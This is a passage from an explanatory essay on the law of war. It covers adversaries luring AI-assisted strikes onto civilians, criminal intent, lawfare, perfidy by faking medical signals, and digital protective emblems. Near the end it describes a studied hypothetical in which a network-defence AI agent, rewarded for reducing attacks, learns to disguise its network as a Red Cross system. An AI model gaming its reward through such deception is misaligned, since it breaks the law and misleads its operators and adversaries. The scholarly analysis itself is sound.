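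It would be safer to hold the deceiver responsible without reducing the responsibility of the army that fires. An officer who orders a bomb dropped on a building has launched an attack, whatever made the building look like a target. The officer should therefore have to do everything feasible to verify that it is one. With an autonomous gun, the same duty would fall on the commander who decided to switch it on. If the officer or commander had done everything feasible and the lure still worked, only the deceiver would be at fault.

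### Honest mistakes and criminal guilt

An army can break the law of war without any of its members committing a crime, because war crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can convict someone of intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but its statute excuses a mistake of fact that rules out the required intent. An officer who honestly believed a shelter was a supply depot did not intend to attack civilians.

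Courts have long applied similar reasoning. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg judged Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops had devastated northern Norway as they retreated. Rendulic had wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. The tribunal acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction because the danger had seemed real to him on the information he had.

The trial judges who convicted Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can be reckless but not merely negligent. The ICC's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers think excludes recklessness. An officer who reads a report that families may be inside the shelter and approves the strike without following it up might therefore be convicted under the Galić standard but not under the ICC's. An officer who never saw the report because the software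 left it out would probably not be convicted under either.

National courts can punish people who did not intend harm, as a Belgrade court did when it convicted Dragoljub Milanović of failing to evacuate his television staff. A state may owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty. But if its army took every feasible precaution and was still deceived, there may have been no violation.

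The deceiver cannot claim to have made a mistake. The ICC's statute covers people who commit a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent, which fits a lured strike well. But the court's judges have generally looked for control over the crime, so a defendant could raise Corn's doubts. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the deceiver knew about the civilians and wanted the strike. The deceiver can destroy most of that evidence, as MI5 destroyed its agents' reports, though for a much less sinister reason.

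A conviction after a lured strike seems unlikely, because the attacking officer may lack criminal intent and the deceiver, who has it, may never be identified.

### What the accuser gains

An adversary can benefit from lawfare without a conviction, just by asking what the other army did to verify the target. That army may then have to disclose how its software works, admit that its review was weak, or refuse to answer, and any of these can reduce its support.

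Article 51(8) protects civilians by holding the attacker to its duties even when the enemy has broken the law, but this also helps a deceiver who accuses the attacker. If the attacking army was careless, the deceiver may keep part of its legal advantage even after the deception is discovered. Weakening the rule would be a poor remedy, since it would expose civilians to both sides' misconduct.

Long before any case reaches court, an army's own lawyers could recommend suspending a system if they no longer trusted it to distinguish soldiers from civilians. An adversary that can deceive the system therefore has more power over an army that takes the law seriously than over one that would ignore the advice.

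But exposure would damage the deceiver more than the attacker. British ministers feared they could not defend their V-1 deception if it became public, even though they meant it to save lives. A government that had lured a bomb onto sheltering families could not claim that purpose.

The legal advantage is therefore real but depends heavily on secrecy, and it probably comes more from delay and embarrassment than from any court judgment. Uncertainty about the law adds to the advantage. Kwik warns that each side could accuse the other of being the attacker and deny its own responsibility. A clear rule that both sides can be responsible for the same deaths would make it harder to shift blame this way, but so far such a rule exists mainly in scholars' proposals.

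### Faking protection instead of a threat

The reverse deception makes soldiers or weapons look protected. White and colleagues imagine a convoy that transmits medical identification codes. The defenders' AI classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. Minutes later, the convoy launches armed drones that kill the defenders.

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by falsely claiming legal protection. The ban does not cover a lured strike, because a lure makes people who are entitled to protection appear not to be.

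The article banning perfidy refers to making an adversary "believe" that someone is protected, and software does not believe anything. In 2024 Kwik preferred the view that only a human can be deceived in this sense, though he thought perfidy was easier to establish when a human operator was also misled. In 2026 White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei argued more broadly that the ban already applies if a false signal makes a system hold its fire as the law requires and the sender uses that restraint to kill people.

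The broader view fits the purpose of the rule better. Otherwise, programming weapons to respect medical signals would make them easier to exploit, which would give armies a reason to program them to ignore those signals. Real ambulance crews would then be in more danger. But the broader view stretches the wording of Article 37, which a criminal court might be reluctant to do.

Software might also discover the trick on its own. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), by Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, considers AI agents that defend military computer networks. An agent rewarded for reducing attacks might learn that hackers tend to leave Red Cross systems alone, and disguise its network as one. Unlike perfidy, misuse of the Red Cross emblem is forbidden even if nobody is harmed. Kwik and Wiese's initial view is that the human operators' lack of intent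 would not matter. It is less certain which digital features count as an emblem, since a network address or a traffic pattern looks nothing like a painted red cross.

The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing an Authenticated Digital Emblem to make signs of protected status harder to fake. It uses digital certificates, so a computer can check whether a claim of protection is genuine. NATO's cyber defence centre has included it in an exercise. Kwik and Wiese think a defensive agent would be extremely unlikely to forge it.

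The emblem could help protect a hospital's computers, but it would do little for families hiding in a warehouse, because most civilians have no right to use the Red Cross emblem. The law still forbids attacking them, yet software that treated a missing certificate as a sign of a military target would put nearly all of them at risk.
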